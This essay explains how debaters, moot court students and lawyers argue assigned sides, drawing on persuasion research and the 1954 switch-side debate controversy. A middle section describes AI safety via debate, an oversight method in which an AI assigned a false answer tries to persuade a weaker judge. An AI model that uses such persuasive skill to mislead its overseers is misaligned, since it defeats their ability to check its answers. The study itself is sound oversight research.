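# Arguing Assigned Positions: What Competitive Debate and Legal Advocacy Teach, and What Carries Over to AI Oversight

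## What is arguing an assigned position, and who does it?

Arguing an assigned position means making the case for a side set by a draw, a role or a client, whatever the advocate believes. Competitive debaters do it in tournaments, law students in moot courts (simulated appeals), and trial lawyers for a living. The adjudicators, courts and juries who decide between them ("judges" for short) know that the sides are assigned and do not take a speech as the speaker's own opinion. Since 2018, some AI safety researchers have also studied the arrangement, hoping that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them argue with each other.

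The final of the 2026 World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), in Sofia, is a typical example. The motion was "This House Opposes the development of AI systems to optimise for human influence", meaning systems that bargain, persuade or engage people's emotions by imitating human behaviour. Two students from the University of Sydney, Jack Story and Udai Kamath, had to support the motion, so they argued against building such systems. A team from Stanford opened for the other side, teams from Sofia and Cambridge followed, and a panel of nine judges gave Sydney the win, according to *Sydney und Belgrade gewinnen WUDC 2026* (2026), a report on the German debating site Achte Minute.

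Under the championship's ordinary rules, debaters do not choose their side. The organisers announce the motion and each team's position together, 15 minutes before the debate. Until it starts, the two partners may confer only with each other, and the only electronic aids they may use are a stopwatch and an offline dictionary. (These rules come from WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), first compiled for the 2015 championship; the timetable in Sofia may have differed.) If Story and Kamath had been assigned the other side, they would have spent those 15 minutes looking for reasons why AI systems should be good at influencing people. Judges have often debated this way themselves. WUDC lists Kamath, for example, among the adjudicators for the next championship, which starts in Ottawa on 27 December 2026.

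### Debate formats

The Sofia debaters used the British Parliamentary format, which has four teams of two. Two teams support the motion as the Government, and two oppose it as the Opposition. The eight speakers alternate between the sides and speak for seven minutes each, and opponents may offer short interjections during the middle five minutes of a speech. On each side, the opening team sets out the case, and the closing team has to add new arguments that are consistent with it. This is hard because the judges rank all four teams from first to fourth, so a closing team is also competing against the opening team on its own side. The Oxford Union, which runs a schools' competition in the same format, warns entrants that they will sometimes have to argue for a position they disagree with.

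In US policy debate, two teams of two compete in each round, and the resolution stays the same for a whole academic year. The 2025–26 high school resolution, printed in the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) magazine *Rostrum* (2026), was that the federal government should significantly increase its exploration or development of the Arctic. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan that falls under the resolution, and the negative team argues against adopting it (NSDA, *Competition Events Guide*, 2017).

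Under the current rules in NSDA's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), each of the four debaters gives an eight-minute "constructive" speech, for new arguments, and later a five-minute rebuttal. Each also questions an opponent for three minutes and answers an opponent's questions for three minutes. The negative team gives the last constructive speech and the first rebuttal, so it speaks for thirteen minutes with only a cross-examination in between. In return, the affirmative team speaks last. College teams follow the same order under the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026), with nine-minute constructive speeches and six-minute rebuttals.

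In policy debate, every team has to argue both sides of the question, a practice called switch-side debate. In the pattern given in NSDA's *Debate 101*, a textbook for beginners, a team that is affirmative in round one is negative in round two. In the knockout rounds of the National Debate Tournament, two teams that have already met swap the sides they had before. Teams that haven't met flip a coin, unless they want opposite sides. Unlike the students in Sofia, policy debaters know the question in advance and have months to prepare, but they cannot prepare only the side they believe in. Whether it is honest to teach students to debate this way has been disputed since the 1950s.

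Lincoln-Douglas debate, named after the Illinois Senate debates of 1858, is one against one and focuses on questions of value. The resolution for March and April 2026 was that the US military ought to abide by the principle of nonintervention. Each side speaks for thirteen minutes in total, the affirmative in speeches of six, four and three minutes and the negative in speeches of seven and six. Three minutes of questioning follow each side's opening speech. Here too, each contestant argues both sides over the course of a tournament. Public Forum, another American format, allows some choice. The team that wins a coin toss before the round may pick either its side or its place in the speaking order. If it picks its side, the other team must argue the opposite one.

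### Moot courts and trials

In a moot court, students argue an appeal. A written problem supplies the facts, and the students dispute how the law applies to them. In the Philip C. Jessup competition, for example, teams argue for two fictional states. The International Law Students Association's (ILSA) *Official Rules* for 2026 give each side 45 minutes, shared between two speakers, neither of whom may take more than 25. Both speakers for the applicant state go first, then both for the respondent, and then each side may reply using up to five minutes it has saved.

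The main practical difference from debate is that moot judges, normally a bench of three, interrupt with questions the speaker has to answer on the spot, while a debate judge listens in silence. Moot students also learn both sides of the problem. A Jessup speaker may appear for either state in different rounds, and the Vis Moot (2025), a competition in commercial arbitration, requires every team to write one memorandum for the claimant and another for the respondent.

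People often confuse moot court with mock trial, which imitates the earlier stage of a case, when the facts are still in dispute. Unlike a moot, a mock trial has witnesses, and students play them as well as the lawyers. The students cross-examine one another, object to evidence and address a jury.

Practising lawyers hold assigned positions in a looser sense. Many can turn a client away, but the "cab-rank rule" in principle requires English barristers to accept a case in their field if they are free and the fee is proper. Once lawyers take a case, they argue only the client's side. A debater who draws the harder side in one round can expect the easier side in a later one, but a defendant gets only one trial, so the opposing lawyer and the court have to protect against a lopsided presentation.

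How much a court depends on the advocates varies with the procedure. In an adversarial procedure, the usual kind in England, the United States and other common-law countries, the opposing parties gather the evidence and choose and question the witnesses, and a neutral judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, which is more common in continental Europe, a judge or another official leads the gathering of evidence and the questioning. At a German criminal trial, for example, the presiding judge studies the investigators' file beforehand and questions the accused and the witnesses first. The lawyers ask their questions next and argue at the end. An inquisitorial judge who suspects that evidence is missing can look for it, whereas an adversarial court mostly sees what the parties chose to present. Many countries mix the two procedures.

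All of these institutions have ancient precedents. Protagoras, who taught argument for a fee in Greece in the fifth century BC, reportedly held that there are two opposed arguments on every subject. An anonymous Greek text from around 400 BC, the *Dissoi Logoi* ("twofold arguments"), argues, for example, first that good and bad are the same and then that they are different. Roman pupils later practised declamation, in which they advised a figure from history or legend facing a decision, or pleaded one side of an invented and often lurid court case. Mitchell (2010), in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, treats American college debate as a modern form of dissoi logoi and describes US government agencies adopting structured debates for intelligence assessment and policy planning.

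### Why AI researchers took an interest

AI researchers turned to debate because they had trouble checking AI systems' answers. Developers often train an AI system by having people rate what it does, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked in *AI safety via debate* how far this method can go. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as their example of a robot doing a backflip, a person could not do the task but can recognize a good result. For still others, a person cannot even judge the answer, because the reasoning is too long or the flaw too subtle to notice. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks like these, which the supervisor could not judge unaided.

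The original proposal for AI debate was a game in which two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most useful true information. That system wins and the other loses. The term "AI debate" now covers similar set-ups in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one.

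OpenAI's 2018 post of the same title, *AI safety via debate*, compares debate between AI systems to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. A juror cannot redo a pathologist's analysis, but may well be able to see that a step in it is weak once a second pathologist points it out. The post's own example is choosing where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller does not have to compare every destination in the world, only to follow one line of argument to a point they can settle.

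For this to work, it must be true of the game that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They treat whether that holds in any given setting as a question for experiment.

They also had a mathematical reason for thinking that a weak judge might be able to settle hard questions. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. Alone, H can answer a question q if it belongs to the class P, the problems that a computer solves quickly. If one system may offer a piece of support x for H to check, the question becomes ∃x H(q, x), "is there an x that satisfies the judge?", which corresponds to the larger class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the question becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "is there an x that still satisfies the judge after every possible reply?" Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the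 size of the question, two perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

Counting primes shows how this happens. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are in a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (about a million trillion trillion). The debater must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and so on. Until this point, the judge has only had to add and subtract. After 100 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

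Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve as much. The theorem requires debaters who always find the best move and a judge who reliably answers the small question at the end, which a tired or biased person may not do.

In the original game, each system chooses its own answer rather than being assigned one, and the two may choose the same answer. The hope is that training makes both truthful because lying loses debates. Researchers assign positions when they want to test this idea, because they need debates in which one debater is wrong. They give one debater the correct answer and the other a false one, then see whether the judge can tell which is correct. The debater with the false answer is in much the same position as a student assigned the weak side of a motion.

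In 2018 AI systems were still far too poor at open-ended conversation to debate in ordinary language, so people played their part in experiments. At OpenAI, two players looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One argued that it showed a cat and the other that it showed a dog. They could lie, but each could also show the judge one pixel of the photograph, which could not be faked. The honest player tended to win, though the games were informal. This was an early human-proxy experiment, in which people play the part of AI systems to test a method of overseeing them. The players' knowledge of the photograph, which the judge lacked, stood in for the abilities a future AI system would have and its supervisor would not.

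Experiments like this usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions before deciding. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time. The consultant and the judge each know as much as they would in a debate, so any advantage that debate has over consultancy should come mostly from the presence of an opponent.

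### Persuading, believing and being right

Sydney's win in Sofia shows that Story and Kamath persuaded the panel, since WUDC awards the win to the team that was most persuasive about what its side had to prove. The result is no evidence of whether they believed the motion, because an advocate can win without being convinced, or become convinced despite losing.

The result in Sofia also doesn't settle whether AI systems that influence people are a bad idea. The Oxford Union tells its young debaters that a motion has no "correct" answer. That may not be true of every motion, but nobody in Sofia had a known answer to check the nine judges against. Courts decide questions that do have a correct answer, such as whether the defendant did it, but usually no one can look that answer up. In AI debate experiments, researchers mostly choose questions whose answers they already know, keep those answers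 from the judge, and count how often the judge is right. Skill at winning from a weak side helps a debater in a tournament, but under this scoring it counts against the method, because each time it works the judge has picked a false answer.

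## How do advocates build a case for a side they did not choose?

Advocates who have just learned their side start by working out what they will have to prove. Suppose a team must support the motion that cities should make public transport free. The wording doesn't specify whether tourists would travel free as well as residents, whether ferries count, or whether "cities" includes small towns. The team that speaks first normally settles these questions by defining the motion. Its opening speaker might say that city governments should stop charging anyone for buses, trams and local trains, and pay for them out of taxes. Judges expect a definition that leaves the other side something to argue. A team that defined free transport as one free Sunday a year would have very little to prove, and the judges would probably hold that against it.

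### Finding the point in dispute

Debaters then look for the points on which the two sides will disagree, since they gain nothing by proving what their opponents accept. Ancient teachers of rhetoric used stasis theory for this, a method historians usually credit to Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek of the second century BC. A man accused of stealing a horse can say that he never took it, that he took it but only borrowed it, that he stole it for a good reason, or that this court has no authority to try him. His choice determines which evidence matters. If he denies taking the horse, testimony from a neighbour who saw him leading it away can defeat his defence, but the same testimony doesn't help the prosecutor if he says he borrowed it.

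US policy debaters use a similar checklist, called the "stock issues". The affirmative team has to show that there is a serious problem (harms), that existing policy will not solve it (inherency) and that its plan would (solvency). The plan must also fall under the year's resolution (topicality). In a debate on free transport, opponents would probably grant that some poor residents struggle with fares, but would dispute solvency.

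Debaters assigned to oppose a proposal can also accept the problem and propose a better remedy, called a counterplan. In *Policy Debate Training*, Steiner and Panetta give the example of students who have to oppose legalising recreational drugs. The students may propose a different way to legalise the drugs, so that the two teams agree on the goal and argue only about the method. A counterplan is especially useful to a team assigned an awkward side, because the team can give up the part of its position that is hardest to defend.

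### Building the chain

Most arguments about policy are chains of cause and effect. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, describe the parts that policy debaters expect. "Uniqueness" is the claim about what happens without the plan. If the plan is to make buses free, the claim might be that traffic is bad and will stay bad. The "link" is the plan's immediate effect, which is that free fares get drivers onto buses. An "internal link" connects this to something people care about, in this case cleaner air because there are fewer cars. The "impact" is the final consequence, fewer deaths from heart and lung disease. The negative team builds "disadvantages" in the same way, but the chain ends in harm.

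An argument that depends on many steps is fragile. If a judge thinks that each of four steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it, the whole argument is only about 41% likely (0.8⁴). Halving the judge's confidence in any one step halves the total, so an opponent can reply well by attacking only the weakest step. The team making the argument can protect itself by offering a separate route to the same result. If two independent arguments are each 41% likely to hold, the chance that at least one holds is about 65%.

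Policy debaters support each step of an argument with a "card", a passage quoted from a published source and headed by a one-line claim (the "tag") and a full citation. They underline the key points and highlight the words they will read aloud. In a sample of 30 college cards from *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025), students read aloud an average of about 67 words per card. One passage the paper uses to illustrate top marks for logic links weakening Turkish confidence in NATO to Turkey considering nuclear weapons, the kind of impact policy debaters favor. Debaters choose which passages to use but must follow rules on how they quote them.

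Policy debate teams gather evidence throughout the season, often from law reviews and academic databases, and meet to try out strategies for both sides. World championship debaters learn the motion just before they speak, so they have to rely on examples they remember.

Once both sides have impacts, debaters usually compare them by size, likelihood and timing. Suppose free fares have a 90% chance of helping 10,000 poor residents next month, and a 30% chance of leading, within five years, to budget cuts that leave 50,000 people without a usable bus. Multiplying size by likelihood makes the harm larger, at 15,000 people against 9,000. The team supporting the motion would answer that its benefit is nearly certain and comes first, and that the council has five years to find the money. Few debaters give figures like these in a speech, but a team that skips the comparison leaves the judge to make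 it alone.

Finally, advocates write answers to the other side's best case. Policy debaters prepare these in advance and file them by the argument they answer. Because debaters switch sides, they have often made the opposing case a few hours earlier and know which replies were hard to answer.

### One motion from both sides

A debate about free public transport illustrates this. Teams with time to prepare could research Tallinn, which stopped charging its residents in 2013, and Luxembourg, which abolished almost all fares in 2020. Each side could make its arguments below before doing any research.

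The Government's most secure argument is that fares keep some poor people from jobs, medical appointments and relatives, and that abolishing fares helps them immediately. The strongest reply is a counterplan to give free passes to people on low incomes and keep charging everyone else, which would cost a fraction as much. The Government can answer that people who qualify for such schemes often don't apply. The two sides are then arguing about how many people the passes would miss, which is a much narrower question than the one in the motion.

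The Government would also argue that free travel takes cars off the road. The Opposition should dispute that free fares would have this effect. Many people drive because it is quicker, or because no bus goes where they are going, and the fare is a small part of their decision. The new passengers might mostly be people who used to walk or cycle. Even if some drivers did switch, others could return to driving because the roads were emptier.

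A less obvious argument is that collecting fares costs money and slows buses, since cities pay for ticket machines and inspectors, and buses wait while passengers pay. Opponents can reply that how much this matters depends on the city. A small bus network may take in little more from fares than it spends collecting them, whereas a large metro may depend on the revenue.

The Opposition's best argument is that if the council doesn't replace the lost fares, it will have to cut services, and the poor residents whom the Government wants to help will wait longer for a bus. The Government can answer by naming a new source of money, such as a local tax on employers. This deals with the threat of cuts, but the Opposition can still argue that the tax revenue would do more good if the council spent it on extra buses.

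The Opposition may add that free buses would be too crowded. The Government's best answer is that rush-hour passengers are mostly commuters, many of whom have monthly passes and so already pay nothing for an extra trip. Most of the new journeys would come at quieter times, when there are empty seats.

Finally, the Opposition can argue that free fares are unfair because people in outlying districts with no bus would pay for other people's travel, including that of tourists. The Government can reply that people who never take the bus already subsidise it, just as people without children pay for schools, and that drivers gain from emptier roads. The point about drivers works only if the judge accepts that free fares reduce traffic. Otherwise, the Government should leave it out and rely on the comparison with schools.

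The Government should concede that fares bring in a lot of money in some cities and that free travel alone won't persuade many drivers. It can then no longer claim a large impact on air pollution, but it can still argue that free travel improves access, which is much harder to deny. The Opposition should concede that fares keep some people at home and that a few small towns might do well to abolish them. If the motion is about cities in general, the Opposition can allow these towns as exceptions, but if the Government has defined it as a policy for small bus networks, conceding the point about towns concedes the debate.

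### Preparing an appeal

In an appeal, the advocate gets a fixed set of facts. Dickerson (2000) describes how this works in moot court in *In re Moot Court*, an introduction written as an imaginary Supreme Court hearing. Students receive a "record", which is usually the lower courts' opinions or a narrative of the facts, and occasionally selected documents from the case. They have several weeks to write a brief for one of the parties, typically 25 to 50 pages long.

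Advocates arguing an appeal need to establish early the standard of review, which is how wrong the lower court must have been before the appeal court will interfere. Finneran (2017), a federal prosecutor who coaches a moot team, explains in *Wherefore Moot Court?* how the standard differs by subject in American courts. On facts, the appeal court looks for "clear error". On most rulings about evidence and the running of the trial, it asks whether the trial judge abused their discretion. It owes the trial judge deference on everything except pure questions of law, and even on those the appellant usually has to show that the mistake was not harmless. A student who draws the appellant's side will therefore try to present the complaint as a question of law, and the opposing student will try to present it as one of fact or discretion.

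Advocates next develop a theory of the case, a short explanation of why the client should win that fits both the facts and the law. Suppose police arrested someone, put his phone in an evidence bag and searched it two days later without a warrant. The appellant's theory might be that the police had plenty of time to ask a judge for a warrant and didn't bother. The prosecution's might be that the other evidence was overwhelming, so the phone made no difference. Each side can use its theory to rank its arguments. As Finneran points out, ordinary law classes train students to spot every issue in a set of facts, while a moot forces them to choose which issues to raise and in what order.

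The theory also shows what the advocate can concede. Stanchi (2008), in *Playing with Fire*, a review of research on how lawyers should handle unfavourable material, reports the advice of the legal scholar Geoffrey Hazard. He thought the strongest position in a close case was the one nearest to conceding, because the court would then have to reject as little as possible of what the other side valued. The appellant in the phone case need only argue that police needed a warrant to search this phone, which was in a bag and out of its owner's reach, not that they always need one to search a phone.

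Teams spend the final weeks rehearsing. According to Dickerson, many practise three to five times a week for three to six weeks, in front of people who interrupt constantly. After each session, the students look up what they could not answer and rework the weak points. Beginners tend to treat the questions as interruptions to a speech. Finneran teaches them to give a direct reply, justify it in two or three sentences, and then repeat it. If a judge asks whether the appellant's rule would stop police from searching a phone in an emergency, the student should say "No", explain that nobody claims there was an emergency here, and repeat that the rule would not prevent emergency searches. Repeating the answer brings the student back to the theory of the case, since police who face no emergency have time to ask for a warrant.

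Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, objected to having moot court students prepare both sides. He said that real lawyers never argue against their own client in public, and that moot students keep "an unhealthy distance" from whichever side they are on. Dickerson also reports the usual defence, that students who have argued the opposing case anticipate its arguments better and can shape their own to undermine them. In 1998 one competition took up Kozinski's proposal and let each team choose a side and keep it.

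Lawyers who have only argued one side can misjudge how they sound. In the 1990s, James Stratman asked lawyers in a Pennsylvania appeal to record their thoughts while writing their briefs, and asked court clerks to do the same while reading them. The lawyers conceded almost nothing. The clerks found this unfair and unhelpful, and dismissed about 70% of the supporting cases in the briefs. Stratman blamed the one-sidedness, but Stanchi is not so sure. The study covered a single case, and the passage Stratman analysed most closely attacked the lower court, to which clerks may feel some loyalty. The lawyer had also pointed out differences between precedents without explaining why they mattered, which is poor advocacy whether or not a brief is one-sided.

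### Which techniques persuade?

A one-sided message contains only supporting arguments, whereas a two-sided message also mentions objections. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises his 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing the two. Across 42 studies, messages that raised objections and refuted them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of r = 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, at r = −0.05. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order.

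These effects are small. If half of all listeners end up persuaded, r = 0.08 means roughly 54% of those who heard the refutation and 46% of those who did not. The average also hides a lot of variation, as O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) showed in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They went back over 30 meta-analyses and calculated a "95% prediction interval" for each, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall. Six of the techniques matter to advocates:

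| Technique | Studies | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning objections, refuted or not | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.072 | −0.112 to 0.251 |
| Stating the conclusion outright | 17 | 0.102 | −0.185 to 0.373 |
| Spelling out the steps of an argument | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 |
| Using stronger arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
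| Giving more evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The average effect of mentioning objections is close to zero partly because it combines messages that refuted the objections with messages that did not. But separating such cases rarely makes a technique dependable. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects under one particular condition, 52 of the averages were statistically significant, but in 49 of those the technique could still plausibly backfire in the next study. Providing more evidence is the only technique in the table whose whole interval lies above zero, which is mildly encouraging for policy debaters, who rely on quoted evidence.

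It is hard to know how far these findings apply to debates and trials, because most of the experiments on two-sided messages concerned politics or advertising, and the audience usually heard one message with nobody there to answer it. Stanchi also reports that speakers on political or social topics gained credibility by refuting objections, while advertisers gained it by admitting a drawback without rebutting it. This may be because people distrust a rebuttal from someone with something to sell. A judge who knows that an advocate was assigned a side might react in either way.

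Advocates also have to decide whether to raise a weakness before the opponent does. One reason to do so comes from William McGuire's "inoculation" experiments in the 1960s. People who had read an attack on a common belief together with a refutation resisted later attacks better than people who had read only supporting arguments, even when the refutation had not covered those attacks. But the effect is weaker on controversial subjects, and there is only modest evidence that answering an attack in advance works better than answering it afterwards.

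Some trial lawyers think it is a mistake to disclose a damaging fact about their own client. They argue that jurors expect lawyers to present the best case they can, and so give extra weight to a damaging fact that comes from the client's own side. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this with students acting as jurors. "Stealing thunder" means revealing the damaging fact before the other side does.

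In a mock civil trial, 148 students heard the case of a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. An expert for the worker's side relied on medical records to testify that asbestos was the cause. At an earlier trial, he had said that this method was not scientifically valid. When the opposing lawyer brought this up, 43% of the students found for the worker's side. When the expert mentioned it himself, 65% did, and when nobody mentioned it, 58% did. The expert gave the same weak excuse whenever the matter came up, that an expert could testify for either side of a controversial question, so the first two versions differed only in order. The 22-point gap between them corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, far more than the average for refuting objections. But with roughly 50 students in each group, the gap amounts to only about 11 verdicts.

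The same researchers had 257 students judge an assault trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's earlier convictions for assault. The convictions again hurt him less when his own lawyer disclosed them than when the prosecutor did, but he did best when they never came up. Stanchi concludes that lawyers should consider whether the fact is likely to come out anyway. She also notes a flaw in the design. When the defence raised the convictions, the judge reminded the jurors that they were irrelevant to guilt, so some of the benefit may have come from the judge's reminder.

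Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, tried to find out why the tactic works. Their mock jurors considered a driver charged over a fatal head-on collision who had been drinking at a party beforehand. They judged him less harshly when he admitted the drinking himself, even if he offered no excuse. It made no difference whether the prosecutor repeated the fact afterwards, so boredom with repeated evidence does not explain the effect. The jurors seem to have reinterpreted the fact, because those who heard it from the driver rated it as weaker and less damaging evidence. In another version, the prosecutor told the jurors that the driver had tried to manipulate them by admitting the drinking first. They then judged him about as harshly as if the prosecutor had revealed it.

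Stealing thunder, or disclosing a weakness before the other side does, may not sway careful listeners. In *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, Howard and colleagues (2006) had some mock jurors do another task while listening to a faster, quieter and more complicated recording. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts among these distracted jurors, but not among those who could concentrate. In a master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) criticized earlier researchers for measuring both persuasion and credibility in different ways. The thesis's own experiment did not support its predictions.

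The tactic probably gains an advocate little with debate and moot judges, who listen closely and recognize it. A concession can still help by narrowing the dispute, as when the Opposition admits that fares keep some poor people at home and offers them free passes. This benefit comes from what remains to be argued, so an opponent cannot undo it by pointing out that the concession was deliberate.

### Cases prepared by AI systems

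AI systems can now do this preparation too. Roush and colleagues built DeepDebater, a program that prepares and delivers both sides of a full policy debate. It divides the work much as a squad would, with separate groups of AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, handling the plan, the harms, the solvency and each link of each advantage. In a typical group, one agent drafts an argument and searches for evidence, often through hundreds of passages, and another criticises the result and can send it back. Other groups then read the finished affirmative case and prepare disadvantages, counterplans and objections to its philosophical assumptions. The evidence comes from a database of more than three million cards that students had used in tournaments, so people had already done much of the selecting.

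Five experienced coaches compared three advantages written by DeepDebater with three written by people, without knowing which were which. On a scale of one to five, they rated DeepDebater's higher for quality, with an average of 4.32 against 3.65. They also thought its tags summarised the evidence more faithfully (4.81 against 4.05). The researchers repeated the exercise three times, but the sample is still small.

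DeepDebater then faced opening speeches written by people in 20 simulated rounds, and Google's Gemini picked it as the winner in 85% of them. Claude and GPT-4.1, judging the same transcripts, gave it 80% and 83%. This agreement doesn't show that people would have decided the same way, since AI models may all favor dense evidence and line-by-line refutation, which Gemini often praised. The human speeches were also written in advance, so DeepDebater did not face a person who could adapt to its case.

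Wu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with a simpler method. They gave a version of GPT-4 the full texts behind their 30 student cards and asked it to cut new cards from them. The two sets did not differ significantly in credibility or emotional appeal, but the students did much better on logic. Cause-and-effect reasoning appeared in 97% of the students' cards and 37% of GPT-4's, which more often just stated facts.

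Length may explain some of this. GPT-4 highlighted only about 24 words per card for reading aloud, roughly a third of what the students chose, and a cause and its effect are hard to fit into 24 words. The two systems also worked differently. GPT-4 had one instruction, one text and no information about how the researchers would score the result. DeepDebater could reject a passage and look for a better one, and a critic checked each draft. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so GPT-4's weakness at cutting cards is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

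## Do advocates come to believe what they argue, and does it matter?

Anyone who prepares an assigned side spends anywhere from minutes to months looking for reasons it is right. Some critics of debate have worried that this teaches students to say things they don't believe, and others that students will come to believe what they say. American colleges argued about both concerns in the autumn of 1954.

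### The quarrel over debating both sides

The national college topic that year was whether the United States should recognise the Communist government of China. US policy was firmly against it, and Senator Joseph McCarthy was still accusing people of communist sympathies. The service academies at West Point and Annapolis and four teachers' colleges in Nebraska forbade their students to debate the topic. Roanoke College in Virginia reportedly refused to argue the affirmative.

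*'See It Now' May Picture Winstead* (1954), in Wake Forest's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, lists the reasons. The Army did not want cadets debating a controversial subject on which the country already had a policy, and West Point suggested farm subsidies instead. The New York Times pointed out that the country had had a policy on subsidies for more than twenty years. The Navy objected that a student on the affirmative would in effect be upholding the Communist party line, which could damage the student and give the enemy propaganda. A congressman warned a debater at Duke that quotations from an affirmative speech "may embarrass you for the rest of your life". The president of the college at Kearney, Nebraska, said that students should not "spend half their time arguing the Communist side", according to Time magazine.

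Most of these objections concern how other people would interpret the speeches. But *Debating Conviction*, Greene and Hicks's history of the controversy, reports that some opponents of the topic also feared that arguing for recognition might make the students themselves more open to communist propaganda.

Many debaters objected to the bans. Princeton's debate panel sent telegrams comparing them to the methods of the Kremlin. When the Naval Academy offered Dartmouth a debate on another topic, Dartmouth's debaters unanimously refused, saying that accepting would tacitly approve the ban (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College*, 1954). *Debating Danger* (1954), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, called the refusals "an actual freezing of thought". The Speech Association of America kept the topic, and debaters argued it at the National Debate Tournament at West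 Point in April 1955.

The bans were about one topic, but in his 1957 article *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides*, Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, objected to switch-side debate on any topic. He argued that a debate is a form of public speaking and that anyone who makes a public statement is committed to it, so students should study and discuss a question until they know where they stand, and then argue for that position. He objected to making students advocate the other side's case as a condition of entering a tournament, but not to having them learn it. Some tournaments at the time offered an alternative by letting a college enter four debaters, two of whom were always affirmative and two always negative.

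Douglas Ehninger replied in 1958 that Murphy had misunderstood the purpose of debate. He saw it as a method of critical inquiry, in which two speakers argue opposing cases as well as they can so that somebody else can decide. On this view the judge doesn't rely on the speakers' sincerity, so nobody is deceived. The two men disagree mainly about whether a tournament speech is a public statement. Ehninger has the stronger argument as long as the speech isn't repeated outside the room. The congressman's warning shows how Murphy could still be right, because someone who reads a quotation years later may not know that the speaker was assigned that side.

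Later defenders went further, claiming that arguing against one's own view does people good. Dennis Day wrote in 1966 that democracy had more to fear from people who were too sure of themselves, so students should have to argue against their convictions. Star Muir defended the practice in 1993 as training in tolerance. He thought that people hold their values more firmly and thoughtfully after looking at them from several points of view, and that a debate lets students try out a view without having to act on it. Steiner and Panetta, who rely on Muir, add that having to research both sides teaches students to support claims with evidence at a time when many people judge claims by emotion.

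In 2005 Ronald Greene and Darrin Hicks, both former debaters, argued that defenders like Day had freed debaters from having to believe their case, but required them to believe in debate itself as the proper way for a democracy to make decisions. During the Cold War, this belief in debate helped Americans see free speech as what set them apart from the Soviet Union. Greene and Hicks also think the habit of detaching oneself from a belief is a mark of class, since professionals and analysts claim authority by appearing impartial in much the same way.

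*Debating Conviction* argues that people treat a commitment to debate as neutral when it is a conviction like any other, which makes it hard to hear students who object to the game itself. It describes Black debaters and coaches who object that competitors treat Black suffering as a reason to vote for or against a plan, and who want to use the round to challenge this. Some of their teams decline to support the year's resolution. The paper does not conclude that debaters should say only what they believe.

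Eric English and five colleagues answered the 2005 article two years later. They cited the events of 1954, when debaters stood up to McCarthyism, as evidence of debate's value, and argued that switching sides breaks down the habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". Greene and Hicks reply that this treats strong conviction as fanaticism. *The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a post on the University of Georgia's debate site, takes up a harder case, whether a student would have to argue that slavery was good. It argues that students can examine and argue a position without adopting it, and will oppose it better afterwards, but accepts that some may refuse as a matter of conscience. Debaters have also used the 2005 article as evidence against their opponents, and *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debate blog The 3NR, offers material for answering it.

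Greene and Hicks could be right about the history, and detached debaters may still be useful to a democracy, even if Cold War liberals were the first to say so. But almost everyone in this argument makes the testable assumption that debaters do become detached and can argue for a side without changing their own beliefs.

### The lawyer's version

Lawyers have faced the same charge for much longer. In England, part of their answer is the cab-rank rule, named after the taxi driver who must take the next passenger in the queue. Barristers may not turn down a case because of who the client is, or because they think the client is guilty or the cause is objectionable. The rule has exceptions, including conflicts of interest, and does not apply to solicitors.

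Its defenders argue mainly that unpopular people need lawyers, and that barristers who cannot choose their clients are less likely to be blamed for representing them. Thomas Erskine, who lost a royal appointment for defending Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* in 1792, added that an advocate who turns down a defendant because the charge seems well founded is acting as the judge before the trial has taken place.

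Critics reply that a barrister who wants to avoid a client can usually claim to be too busy. Some lawyers also reject the principle. In 2023 more than a hundred lawyers, including some barristers, declared they would not prosecute peaceful climate protesters or act for new fossil fuel projects.

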